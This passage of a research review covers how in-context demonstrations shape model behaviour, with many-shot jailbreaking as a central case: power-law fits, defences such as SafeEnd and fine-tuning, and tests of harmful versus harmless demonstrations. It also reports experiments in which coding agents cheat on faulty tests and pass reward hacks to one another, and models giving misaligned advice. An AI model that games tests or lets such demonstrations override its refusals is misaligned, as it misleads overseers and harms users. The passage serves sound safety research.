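Researchers have traced some of this copying to particular attention heads, the components of a model that retrieve information from earlier tokens. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, illustrate this with "waxwing", which a model may process as "w", "ax" and "wing". Suppose the word has appeared once and the model has just reached another "w":

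1. When the model first processed "ax", another attention head recorded that the preceding token was "w".
2. At the new "w", the induction head uses this record to attend to "ax".
3. It raises the probability that "ax" comes next.
4. After "ax", the same process makes "wing" more probable.

The same mechanism can continue a demonstration's layout. If "Answer:" has always preceded "Positive", an induction head will favour "Positive" after the next "Answer:".

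*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) argued that these heads play a major role in in-context learning generally, beyond literal copying. They are certainly important for some tasks. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), disabling them reduced two small models to guessing on artificial token sequences.

For ordinary tasks, function-vector heads seem to matter more than induction heads. Function-vector heads carry a compact representation of the task, such as giving a word's opposite. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) compared the two types and found that disabling function-vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Some heads do both jobs, so the study also disabled induction heads while sparing the strongest function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters,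 this reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Many function-vector heads had behaved like induction heads earlier in training, so copying may be a step towards the more abstract mechanism.

Copying may not be a necessary step in learning a task from demonstrations. Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, trained a model without rewarding it for predicting tokens that an induction head could copy. The model was much worse than an ordinary one at repeating random sequences, but almost as good at tasks such as naming a country's capital (19.5% against 20.6%). When the researchers removed demonstrations that contained the right answer, it did better than the ordinary model (22.1% against 15.1%).

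### Copying words or meanings

Feucht and colleagues found that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the meaning of a whole word. Disabling these heads impaired translation but left exact copying intact. When they instead disabled 32 of Llama-2-7B's token induction heads, the model paraphrased a sentence it was asked to repeat. In the same test, Llama-3-8B rewrote a loop in a computer program as a single line that did the same thing. Both models kept the content but lost the exact form, so models can copy the two through partly separate mechanisms.

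Neither route is quite the same as applying a rule. *From Copying to Composition* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used invented words to distinguish applying rules from copying. The prompts gave endings for "big" (-or), "small" (-il), "one" (-um) and "many" (-nak), and examples such as "big one zud = zud-or-um". The model had to complete "big many wug". Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest example gives "wug-or-um".

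Six of the 17 models strongly preferred the copied answer, eight strongly preferred the correct one, and three fell in between. Size did not explain the difference, because the 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied the answer while the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B applied the rule.

The amount of training may partly explain this. Somewhere between 336 and 630 billion tokens into OLMo-2-7B's training, the requested meaning began to influence its answers more than the closest example did. Pythia trained on only about 300 billion tokens. But more training isn't always enough, since 11 of 16 other training runs never became reliably better than chance at choosing the correct form.

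## How demonstrated compliance accumulates and what safe demonstrations undo

Many demonstrations of harmful compliance can weaken a model's refusals. The effect grows with the number of demonstrations, consistent with the accumulation prediction, and follows a fairly regular curve. In one recent set of experiments, a single demonstration of refusal undid most of the effect, but only when it came after the request.

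### The power law

In 2024 Cem Anil and others measured the surprisal of harmful responses after different numbers of demonstrations. It fell as a power of that number, n, towards a floor. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, give the formula as:

surprisal = C × n^(−α) + K

- **K** is the floor, the surprisal that would remain after an unlimited number of demonstrations.
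- **C** is how far above the floor the surprisal is after one demonstration.
- **α** sets how quickly that distance shrinks. If α is 0.5, four times as many demonstrations halve it.

The table works through an invented case in which C is 4 nats, α is 0.5 and K is 0.1 nats.

| Demonstrations | Surprisal of the harmful response | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 nats | 2% |
| 4 | 2.1 nats | 12% |
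| 16 | 1.1 nats | 33% |
| 64 | 0.6 nats | 55% |
| 256 | 0.35 nats | 70% |

Each demonstration lowers the surprisal by less than the one before. Similarly, if priming in people is error-driven, later primes should add less to cumulative priming than earlier ones. The floor keeps the probability from exceeding 90% here.

Arora and colleagues compared how well the power law and three other formulas, one derived from Bayesian inference, fit the curves from seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 405 billion parameters. All four had a typical error of 16% to 17% of the average probability, and most of the differences between them weren't significant. The shape of the curve therefore can't show whether a model is inferring a task, correcting errors or copying. These curves come from prompts whose demonstrations all show the same behaviour, so the curve may differ when a prompt mixes harmful and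 harmless ones.

Surprisal is also an imperfect measure of conduct, because it depends on every word of a response. If a model has learned only that answers come as bulleted lists, a harmful bulleted list will have lower surprisal, but the model may still refuse. Bigelow and colleagues' persona experiments avoid this problem. The persona answered "Yes" to half of the questions and "No" to the other half, so copying a word or a layout couldn't have produced its pattern of answers, yet those answers still became more probable with more demonstrations. Something other than form can therefore accumulate, although agreeing with a nasty statement is very different from carrying out a harmful request.

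### Delaying the effect or weakening it

If the floor is low enough to ignore, the power law becomes a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales:

log surprisal = log C − α log n

Safety training could raise the line's starting level (log C) or flatten its slope (α). A higher starting level only delays the effect. With α at 0.5, doubling C quadruples the number of demonstrations needed to reach the same surprisal. A flatter slope makes each further demonstration less effective. If α falls from 0.5 to 0.25, halving the surprisal requires multiplying the number of demonstrations by 16 instead of 4.

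The same distinction applies to the curve that Bigelow and colleagues fitted, in which the log odds of the persona's answer are b + γN^(1−α). (Their α is a different constant from the power law's.) The persona's answer becomes the more likely one when the log odds reach zero, at:

N = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

If b is −4, γ is 1 and α is 0.5, this happens after 16 demonstrations. Lowering b to −8 delays it to 64. Bigelow and colleagues changed the starting level directly with steering vectors, and their formula predicted the resulting turning points with a correlation of 0.97. Near such a point, a few more demonstrations can change the model's usual behaviour.

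Ordinary instruction tuning seems mainly to delay unwanted behaviour. Arora and colleagues compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful requests and personality questions. Tuning made the unwanted behaviour less likely at first, but enough demonstrations still brought it back. Arora and colleagues conclude that tuning changes the probability a model assigns to a task but leaves what it has learned about the task intact.

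### Two repairs

More specific training can do better. Ackerman and Panickssery (2025), in *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, reproduced the power law in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tested two defenses. The first removes the standard markers that separate user and assistant turns from the user's text, so that demonstrations no longer look like the assistant's own earlier replies. The second fine-tunes the model on about 4,000 examples. Some contain many bad demonstrations followed by a proper response, while others are ordinary conversations and number puzzles, included to preserve the model's other abilities.

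In three of the four test sets, the demonstrations showed an assistant answering harmful requests, and in the fourth they showed it insulting the user. The table gives the share of responses that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged appropriate. "Many" means 48 demonstrations, except in the third set, where it means 28.

| Test set | None | 4 | Many | Many, markers stripped | Many, fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
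| Harmful requests, first set | 95% | 96% | 56% | 99% | 98% |
| Harmful requests, second set | 99% | 94% | 71% | 100% | 99% |
| Harmful requests, third set | 99% | 97% | 79% | 100% | 96% |
| Insults | 98% | 58% | 4% | 27% | 100% |

A second judge, GPT-4 Turbo, gave similar figures, except that it accepted 46% of the responses in the insults set when the markers were stripped.

Insults and harmful answers were about equally rare without demonstrations, but four demonstrations made insults common and hardly affected harmful answers. A behaviour's starting rate is therefore a poor predictor of how fast it accumulates. Models may pick up insults more easily from a few examples, or safety training may do less to prevent them.

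Stripping the markers changed only the form of the demonstrations, yet it almost eliminated harmful answers. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that a model may stop copying an opening phrase when the line break before it changes. But the markers also identify the speaker, so without them the model may treat the demonstrations as text the user pasted in rather than as its own earlier answers. Ackerman and Panickssery suspect, more simply, that an 8-billion-parameter model can't make sense of unfamiliar markers. If so, stripping the markers would protect larger models less.

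The next table shows how the repairs affected the power law. The starting level is the logarithm of the average surprisal per token, and the slope is how much that logarithm changes each time the number of demonstrations doubles.

| Test set | Markers stripped: start, slope | Fine-tuned: start, slope | Both: start, slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, first set | 0.05, −0.022 | 0.10, −0.011 | 0.10, −0.013 |
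| Harmful requests, second set | 0.18, −0.003 | 0.16, +0.010 | 0.21, +0.003 |
| Harmful requests, third set | 0.19, −0.007 | 0.16, +0.002 | 0.18, +0.001 |
| Insults | 0.37, −0.013 | 0.35, +0.001 | 0.37, +0.005 |

Stripping the markers made the slope significantly flatter than in the unrepaired model in all three sets of harmful requests. Fine-tuning flattened it further, and in three of the four sets it turned slightly positive, so more demonstrations made the bad response less probable. Perhaps the model had learned to treat a long run of bad demonstrations as a reason to refuse. The slope stayed negative in the first set, where Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that harmful answers would start to reappear at about 256 demonstrations. That many would need four times as much text as the model can take.

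These results conflict with those of Anil and others, who found that similar repairs raised the starting level and left the slope unchanged. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to their training data, which included demonstrations without the standard markers. The number of demonstrations may also matter, since Anil and others used hundreds on larger models, whereas Ackerman and Panickssery fitted straight lines to at most 48. A straight line has no floor, so a repair that raised the floor could look like one that reduced α.

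Fine-tuning had few side effects. The model refused harmless requests less often than before and scored about the same on a test of conversation. It was just as good at learning a new task from demonstrations, labeling ones and zeros as odd and even. A model can therefore stop picking up bad conduct from its context without losing in-context learning in general. In long conversations, however, its ordinary answers had fewer lists and less explanation, and the judges preferred the original model's answers.

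### One refusal after the request

Developers can also add demonstrations of safe behaviour to the prompt without changing the model. In-Context Defense, an earlier method of this kind, uses several examples of refusal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, found that ten such examples reduced Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's rate of harmful answers only from 63.5% to 55.0%.

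Their own method, SafeEnd, adds a single example, the same for every prompt, between the user's request and the model's reply. The example is a request for help with bypassing security checks, followed by a two-sentence refusal. The table shows how often four models gave harmful answers to requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, after many harmful demonstrations.

| Model | No defence | SafeEnd |
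|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | 4.2% |

The improvement is much smaller for the two commercial models, which already resisted the demonstrations fairly well. All four models date from 2024 or 2025. SafeEnd also reduced harmful answers to zero in two kinds of attack that work through conversation instead of a long run of demonstrations.

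The rates without a defence are somewhat uncertain. Qwen's rate with 32 demonstrations is 39.5% in the main results but 22.0% in a later test, where it reaches 39.5% only with more demonstrations. Llama's 63.5% is likewise reported both as its rate with 32 demonstrations and as a peak at 64. The drop is large either way, and with SafeEnd the rates stayed low even with 256 demonstrations.

The models remained nearly as useful for ordinary tasks, with none losing more than 0.7 points on seven tests of mathematics, knowledge, conversation and long documents. With SafeEnd, the request is no longer the last thing in the prompt, so a model could avoid harm simply by overlooking the request. If that were happening, scores on ordinary questions should have fallen more.

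Excessive refusal, where a model declines harmless requests that look harmful, rose only slightly in Llama, from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another. In Qwen it rose from 19.3% to 19.7% on the first test but doubled from 1.6% to 3.2% on the second.

### Drift in the model's internal states

Chen and colleagues explain both the attack and the defence with a drift in the model's activations. They recorded the activations for one harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 harmful demonstrations. After one demonstration, the activations resembled those for other harmful requests. They moved steadily away from these as demonstrations were added, and after 16 they resembled those for harmless requests. On their account, each harmful demonstration works like a small step of fine-tuning on harmful data, and the safe demonstration works like a step in the opposite direction.

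The drift fits this account, but it would also be expected if the model were gradually changing its belief about what kind of assistant it is, as Bigelow and colleagues propose. The fine-tuning comparison relies partly on Dherin and colleagues' proof, which doesn't show that the implied weight change corrects errors.

The safe demonstration also can't move the model's internal state at the request back, because the request comes first and a model never revises its earlier states. Any correction has to happen in later states, as it did with Ding's garden-path sentences. If refusals work the same way, SafeEnd outweighs the harmful demonstrations without erasing them, and their influence could return as the conversation continues.

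One refusal also lowers harmful compliance far more than one ordinary learning step would. Under the simplified error-driven rule, with the rate of 0.13 that fits human priming, a single refusal would lower compliance from 63.5% to about 55%. Lowering it to 4.2% takes a rate of about 0.93. But at that rate, one harmful demonstration would make compliance almost certain, and compliance actually builds up gradually. Chen and colleagues attribute the outsized effect of refusals to safety training, which has already taught the model to refuse. That is plausible, but it would mean that most of the effect comes from the earlier training and that the demonstration mainly triggers what the model already learned.

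### Recency, wording or a reminder of the rule

The effect of a safe example depends heavily on its position. Llama still gave harmful answers 58.0% of the time when the same example came at the start of the context, and 42.5% of the time when it came in the middle of the harmful demonstrations.

The persistence prediction concerns neutral intervening text, so the weak effect of a refusal at the start does not contradict it. Here, dozens of compliant demonstrations came between the refusal and the request, and competing structures may weaken priming in people too.

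Recency may explain why the example works better in the late position, but not why it works at all. The model might be copying the wording of a refusal, or the example might activate a rule the model has already learned. Or any text after the request might have the same effect by interrupting the run of harmful demonstrations.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) separated the effect of a refusal's wording from the effect of the reason given for it. They put three ordinary demonstrations and two safe ones in the context of base models. The safe ones contained a stock refusal such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", an explanation of why the request is harmful, or both. The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of harmful requests and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

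| Safe demonstrations | Harmful requests answered | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal only | 6%, 1% | 58%, 65% |
| Reason only | 6%, 6% | 81%, 84% |
| Both | 4%, 3% | 52%, 65% |

The reasons alone protected nearly as well as the other versions, so copying a refusal phrase isn't necessary for safety. The stock phrase made the model refuse many more harmless requests. Mistral-7B showed the same pattern.

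Even a phrase unrelated to refusal can make a model answer fewer harmless requests. When Kim and Kim fine-tuned Llama on reasons alone, it answered 71% of the harmless requests in one set. When they added "Thank you for asking!" to the start of every reason, it answered only 44%, close to the 39% it answered after training with stock refusals. With 15 differently worded refusals, it answered 55%. A fixed opening therefore seems to make the model more likely to respond to alarming words instead of the request's meaning. These results come from fine-tuning, so the effect of demonstrations in a prompt may differ somewhat.

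By this reasoning SafeEnd should cause a lot of excessive refusal, because its example is mostly a stock phrase. It caused little, perhaps because Chen and colleagues tested chat models, which had already learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

Some evidence also suggests that stating the rule is enough. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested small models against six attacks that don't rely on many demonstrations. An opening instruction that described the model as a safe assistant and told it to refuse harmful requests raised Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses from 75.6% to 98.8%. Adding three refusals to the instruction lowered the share of safe responses by an average of 0.9 points across five models, while adding three neutral examples, such as a question about the capital of France,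 raised it by 0.1 points.

With an instruction that described safe answers as the model's task, both kinds of example did harm, lowering the share by 8.7 and 6.6 points. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples strengthen the first kind of instruction and weaken the second. But the strengthening appears only if the average excludes the one model that reasons before it answers, and even then it is small. The results show more clearly that refusals placed before the request were no better than neutral examples.

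None of these experiments put other kinds of text in SafeEnd's position. The table lists four kinds that would help distinguish the explanations, with the result each explanation predicts. "Works" means harmful answers become much rarer.

| Text after the request | Any interruption is enough | The refusal's wording matters | Reminding the model of the rule matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless question, ordinary answer | Works | Fails | Fails |
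| Harmless question, stock refusal | Works | Works | Fails |
| Harmful question, reasons but no stock refusal | Works | Fails | Works |
| The rule in one sentence, no example | Works | Fails | Works |

Researchers should also test SafeEnd's example immediately before the request. In Chen and colleagues' comparison, it was both the most recent text and the only safe example after the request. If it works as well just before the request, recency is probably enough to explain its effect. If it works only after the request, the model may be treating the refusal as its answer to the harmful request.

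## Do models copy the form of compliance or its harmful content?

In most of the models that researchers have tested, demonstrations of compliance weaken refusals more when they answer harmful questions than when they answer harmless ones. Most of the effect therefore comes from the harmful content rather than from the form of the answers, such as a cheerful opening followed by numbered steps. Form can still matter, since a compliant opening phrase makes the demonstrations more effective in some models and less effective in at least one.

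### Mixing harmless and harmful demonstrations

Dai and Patel gave four chat models a series of demonstrations in which an assistant did what a user asked, followed by a new harmful request. Some of the requests in the demonstrations were harmful and the rest were ordinary. A version of GPT-OSS-20B that no longer refuses wrote the answers to both kinds, so the two sets of answers should have a similar style. Each model was tested on 1,404 harmful requests twice, with a different sample of demonstrations each time.

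If a model learns only a form, or a general habit of complying, its compliance should depend on the total number of demonstrations, harmful and harmless. If it learns only from the harmful ones, adding harmless ones should have no effect. Both kinds could also matter, with the harmless ones amplifying or diluting the effect of the harmful ones.

Dai and Patel tested whether only the total number of demonstrations matters. They fixed the total at values from 4 to 128 and varied the harmful share from none to all. In Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B and Gemma-4-31B, the harmful share had a significant effect on compliance at every total, and compliance generally rose as the share increased. GPT-OSS-20B hardly responded to either kind of demonstration.

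A priming account might explain this by something like a lexical boost, since harmful demonstrations share more vocabulary with a harmful request than ordinary ones do. Dai and Patel therefore tried two other sets of harmless demonstrations. One used harmless requests that look harmful. The other used harmful requests that a model had rewritten to be safe while keeping their general sentence structure. For example, a request for instructions for building a bomb became a request for instructions for building a PC. The three susceptible models showed the same trend with both sets, so the effect depended on meaning, unlike the priming that Bock and Loebell found.

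The comparison can't rule out an effect of form, because the assistant complied in every demonstration, whatever the mix of harmful and harmless ones. But form alone clearly wasn't enough to make Llama-3.1-8B comply with harmful requests more often. After 64 demonstrations of compliance, a quarter of them harmful, it complied with harmful requests 10.5 percentage points less often than with no demonstrations.

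Dai and Patel next held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added harmless ones. The last column of the table, calculated from their regression, shows how adding 32 harmless demonstrations changes the odds of harmful compliance.

| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | 0.50 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | 0.96 (not significant) |
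| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 1.12 |

In Llama and Gemma, demonstrations of harmless compliance roughly halved the odds of harmful compliance, whereas copying the form of compliance would have raised them. The harmless demonstrations always came before the harmful ones, so they didn't move the harmful ones further from the request. Dai and Patel suggest that ordinary helpful answers reinforce the model's usual character as a helpful and harmless assistant. That fits Bigelow and colleagues' view that demonstrations are evidence about what kind of assistant is speaking.

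These rates count every response that a classifier didn't label as a refusal, including vague or useless ones. That may be one reason Llama's rate was so high before it saw any demonstrations.

### What preference training changes

Demonstrations of harmless compliance did make one version of OLMo more likely to comply with harmful requests. Its developers released the model after each stage of training, so Dai and Patel could compare the stages. After supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from sample responses, adding 32 harmless demonstrations multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.4. The effect disappeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, and did not return after reinforcement learning, the final stage.

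The early version may have been copying a form, or it may have picked up a general willingness to do as asked. The harmless demonstrations showed both, so the result fits either explanation. Dai and Patel favour the second and think preference training separates cooperation in general from answering harmful requests. The evidence comes from one family of models, and the training stages differ in data as well as method.

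### Copying the opening words

To measure directly how much models copy form, Dai and Patel began every demonstrated answer with the same words, either "Answer:" or "Sure I can help with that!"

A model can copy the form of demonstrations and still refuse. When Llama saw equal numbers of harmless and harmful demonstrations, 86.9% of its refusals began with "Answer:" in one condition, and 51.5% began with "Sure I can help with that!" in the other. A model can also become much more compliant while hardly copying the form. Demonstrations without a fixed opening raised Gemma's compliance by 34 to 42 points, but when demonstrations began with "Answer:", Gemma used that opening in fewer than 3% of its responses.

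Gemma opened 52.1% of its compliant responses and 0.1% of its refusals with "Sure I can help with that!" Dai and Patel conclude that a refusal in Gemma overrides the format of the demonstrations. But the figures would look the same if writing that opening made Gemma unlikely to refuse.

Opening the demonstrations with the "Sure" phrase raised harmful compliance by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo, compared with demonstrations that had no fixed opening, so form does seem to help harmful conduct carry over in those models. In Gemma the phrase lowered compliance by 19 to 23 points, so copying it can't be what makes harmful demonstrations effective there. The phrase may make Gemma more cautious, or it may replace the way Gemma normally begins a compliant answer.

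Dai and Patel did not compare how much compliance the two openings produced. The gain in Llama and OLMo might therefore come from the meaning of "Sure I can help with that!" or from every answer starting with the same words.

### The most recent examples

Harmful demonstrations worked best immediately before the request. With 32 harmful and 32 harmless demonstrations, putting the harmful ones last instead of first raised compliance by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo. Putting them in the middle of the harmless ones worked about as poorly as putting them first. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless demonstrations, Gemma complied 51.1% of the time when the harmful ones came last. In the other arrangements it complied 22% to 32% of the time, not far above its rate with no demonstrations.

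A priming account would predict this, because recent primes also influenced people more in Hwang's experiments. But the view that the model infers how the assistant currently behaves would predict it too.

### Where wrong examples take hold

Earlier work on wrong labels suggests how a model could copy content selectively without inferring anything about the assistant's character. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) gave 11 models up to 40 classification examples with either correct or consistently wrong labels.

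They then converted the internal state at each layer into a provisional answer. In the early layers, accuracy was similar whether the demonstrations had correct or wrong labels. The two accuracies diverged sharply at what the researchers call a critical layer, which in GPT-J was usually layer 13 or 14 of 28. After that, accuracy kept rising with correct labels and fell with wrong ones. When the researchers removed everything after layer 16, GPT-J's average accuracy with wrong labels rose from 37% to 48%, while its accuracy with correct labels hardly changed.

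Most of the damage came from attention heads in the later layers, which Halawi and colleagues call false induction heads. When the new item was a vegetable, for example, such a head attended to the labels that followed earlier vegetables and made those labels more probable, even if they were wrong. Disabling five of these heads, about 1% of all heads, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and wrong demonstrations by an average of 38.9% across 14 datasets. The researchers chose the heads using an artificial task, so they were not specific to one subject.

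A similar head could explain why harmful demonstrations have more effect than harmless ones on a harmful request. It would attend to earlier harmful requests and copy the compliance that followed them, but nobody has shown that this happens. Halawi and colleagues studied labels in models from 2023 or earlier, and their method left most of the accuracy gap unexplained. A head that relies on matching examples would also have little to copy when the new question is about an unrelated topic.

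### From risky advice to unrelated questions

Yet bad examples on one subject can change a model's answers on others. Researchers first saw this when models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of bad behaviour started to misbehave in other areas, which they called emergent misalignment. In 2025 Nikita Afonin and others reported that examples in the context can have the same effect without any change to the weights. They attributed the effect to a conflict between safety and following the context, and found that telling a model to prioritise the context made the effect stronger.

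Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, tested how much of the effect depends on presentation. They showed Gemini 3.1 Pro the same eight pieces of risky advice, about either finance or extreme sports, as demonstrations or as excerpts from documents. They then used another model to judge Gemini's answers to 64 questions.

With financial advice, 30.6% of answers were misaligned after demonstrations and 0.6% after documents. For sports, the figures were 32.3% and 0.8%. The gap was nearly as large on 35 questions unrelated to money, health, danger or crime. For example, when asked about feeling isolated after moving abroad, the model recommended cutting off all contact with friends and family back home. Human reviewers who didn't know which condition an answer came from found a similar gap.

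In a further experiment, Liu and colleagues presented one set of financial advice in several ways.

| How the context presented the advice | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as bad examples | 0% |
| Questions and answers marked as other people's cases | 0.8% |
| Log of an assistant's answers | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to continue in that manner | 52.3% |
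| Documents, with the same instruction | 68.0% |

Shared layout explains very little of the misalignment. Questions and answers had almost no effect when the context marked them as something other than the assistant's own behaviour. Harmful documents, which lacked that layout, had the largest effect once the prompt told the model to continue in the same manner. The harmful content was also necessary, since none of the answers were misaligned when Liu and colleagues replaced these documents with safe ones of the same length and kept the instruction.

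The instruction was to keep the attitude and decision rule of the examples as well as their style, so a model that followed it would give bad advice after bad examples and good advice after good ones. This makes the last two rows less surprising than they look. The plain demonstrations are better evidence that conduct can spread from examples to a model's answers, because they came without that instruction.

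Shared tone is a more plausible explanation than shared layout. Reckless advice tends to sound bold and absolute, and a model that carried this tone into a question about loneliness might recommend something drastic. The safe documents had a similar tone, which counts against this explanation, but the match may be imperfect because it is hard to make cautious advice sound reckless. A better test would use sensible advice in a bold tone and dangerous advice in a careful one.

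The effect also did not grow with more demonstrations. In one set of runs with the financial examples, about 40% of the answers were misaligned after two to eight demonstrations, but only 8% after 64, as refusals became more common. The runs used only one set of examples, so the particular examples or the length of the prompt might explain the drop. Still, the result is very different from the steady growth researchers have measured in compliance with harmful requests.

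Many models showed no effect. Grok 4.1 gave misaligned answers about 11% of the time after financial demonstrations, but in a smaller test GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 never did. Even Gemini gave no misaligned answers when a system message, which carries more authority than the user's text, described the examples as untrusted evidence.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

AI agents often see one another's work, which can unintentionally act as a demonstration. An agent here is a model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as writing and running code. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents from six frontier models. Most of the agents used OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna.

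Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade code written to fit the test and told the agent to report the problem if it couldn't complete the task. Agents in a team could also read a record of their teammates' code. An automatic system labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so cheats were labelled "accepted" and correct solutions "rejected".

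Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, compared with 4% of those who had seen only honest work. All the OpenAI models showed this pattern, though at different rates. Claude Opus 5.5 instead reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it had seen an accepted cheat.

Rejecting the cheat reduced cheating but did not stop it. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, the share of agents that cheated fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw a cheat still cheated.

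Cheating also carried over to new problems. On a second problem with an empty record, 70% of agents cheated if they had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, compared with 32% if they had not. Most of the agents in the first group had probably cheated already, and their own code was still in the conversation. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where the code carried no labels, cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The carry-over therefore seems to depend heavily on what remains in the context.

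### A form, a method or a permission

Priming is a poor explanation for most of this. In the first experiment, every agent that cheated wrote its own code, so the agents weren't copying text word for word. The effect was also far larger than ordinary priming. A single example of an accepted cheat raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%, which multiplies the odds by about 62. Human priming without shared words multiplies the odds by 1.67 on average.

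Vaid argues that agents learn what the group permits. The best evidence comes from agents that had no cheat to imitate. When their only cue was a sentence in the instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without the sentence, only 4 of 68 cheated, but those agents believed they were in a team, so the comparison isn't perfectly matched. Changing the label on the same code, which leaves the code's form unchanged, also had a large effect.

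Work on other rules supports this reading. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models choose a supplier under an environmental regulation that ruled out the cheapest ones. The models followed the rule less often when they learned what happened to other agents after an audit, or when a manager approved an exception. In one condition, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% after the prompt mentioned a small fine and a low risk of being caught. The models had no example of rule-breaking to copy, only information about its consequences.

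Permission can't be the whole explanation, since most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". The rejected cheat still showed them how to pass a test that correct code could not pass. Some agents may cheat just because they see honest attempts fail. In one experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while none cheated when the record was empty.

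A rejected cheat might also keep some influence, just as a misreading of a sentence still influences readers after they correct it. Vaid's experiments don't separate this possible effect from the usefulness of the method. Showing agents a rejected cheat that no longer works could separate the two. Agents should ignore the cheat if only its usefulness matters, but priming would still make them more likely to try it.

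Agents can pick up a cheat even when it is presented in a completely different form, which is hard to explain by priming. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained an agent in a way that led it to cheat on coding tests, then gave other agents either ten of its programs or a plan it had written in ordinary language. The table shows how often the other agents cheated on a new task at their first attempt.

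| Model | After ten programs | After a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 0.0% | 12.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.8% | 10.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.5% | 13.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.9% | 6.4% |

Llama-3.3-70B never cheated after reading the programs, which had the same form as the code it was about to write, but it cheated fairly often after reading a plan, which had a different form. However, an agent with a plan has also been told what to do, so the last column measures following instructions as well as imitation.

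Form still affected how readily the agents adopted a cheat from code. The programs in the table mostly cheated through a configuration file that changed how the software reported test results. Programs from another agent mostly exited the test early with a signal that it had succeeded. After ten of these early-exit programs, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated 18.6% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro 14.7%. Hu and colleagues think the configuration file spread more easily because it looked like an ordinary part of a software project. When Gemini agents passed the early-exit cheat along a chain on hard tasks, it became more common as the comments justifying it grew more persuasive. In both cases the form seems to have made the cheat look legitimate, which is different from making a structure easier to reuse.

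## When grammar affects refusal without any demonstration

The grammar of a harmful request can affect whether a language model refuses it, even when the context contains no demonstrations. In that case, the effect must come from the model's training. A researcher who overlooks this could mistakenly attribute the effect to demonstrations.

### One request in eight forms

In *Mood Matters*, Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) began with 100 harmful requests phrased as commands. They had a language model rewrite each one in seven other grammatical forms with the same meaning, and checked samples by hand. The rewrites changed the mood (such as from command to question), tense or voice, or replaced verbs with nouns. An earlier study had changed tense and mood together, so it couldn't show which of the two weakened refusals.

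The researchers tested 16 chat models of up to 70 billion parameters, from eight families. They sampled ten responses to each request and counted a failure if any of the ten was harmful. Every model failed more often on the worst form than on the imperatives. The increase ranged from 15 percentage points in Tulu-3 70B to 71 in Apertus 8B. In three families, the increase was larger for the bigger model.

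The same form was worst in all 16 models, so chance is an unlikely explanation, even though picking the worst of seven forms tends to exaggerate an effect. The ten attempts matter more for interpreting the figures, because a request that draws a harmful answer 10% of the time has a 65% chance of drawing at least one in ten attempts. In Gemma-2 2B, the increase was 60 points over ten attempts but 24 when the model always chose the most probable next token.

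Deep alignment, a defence that trains models to refuse even after the start of a harmful response, reduced the increase in Gemma-2 9B only from 25 points to 19.

### Harm is still detectable

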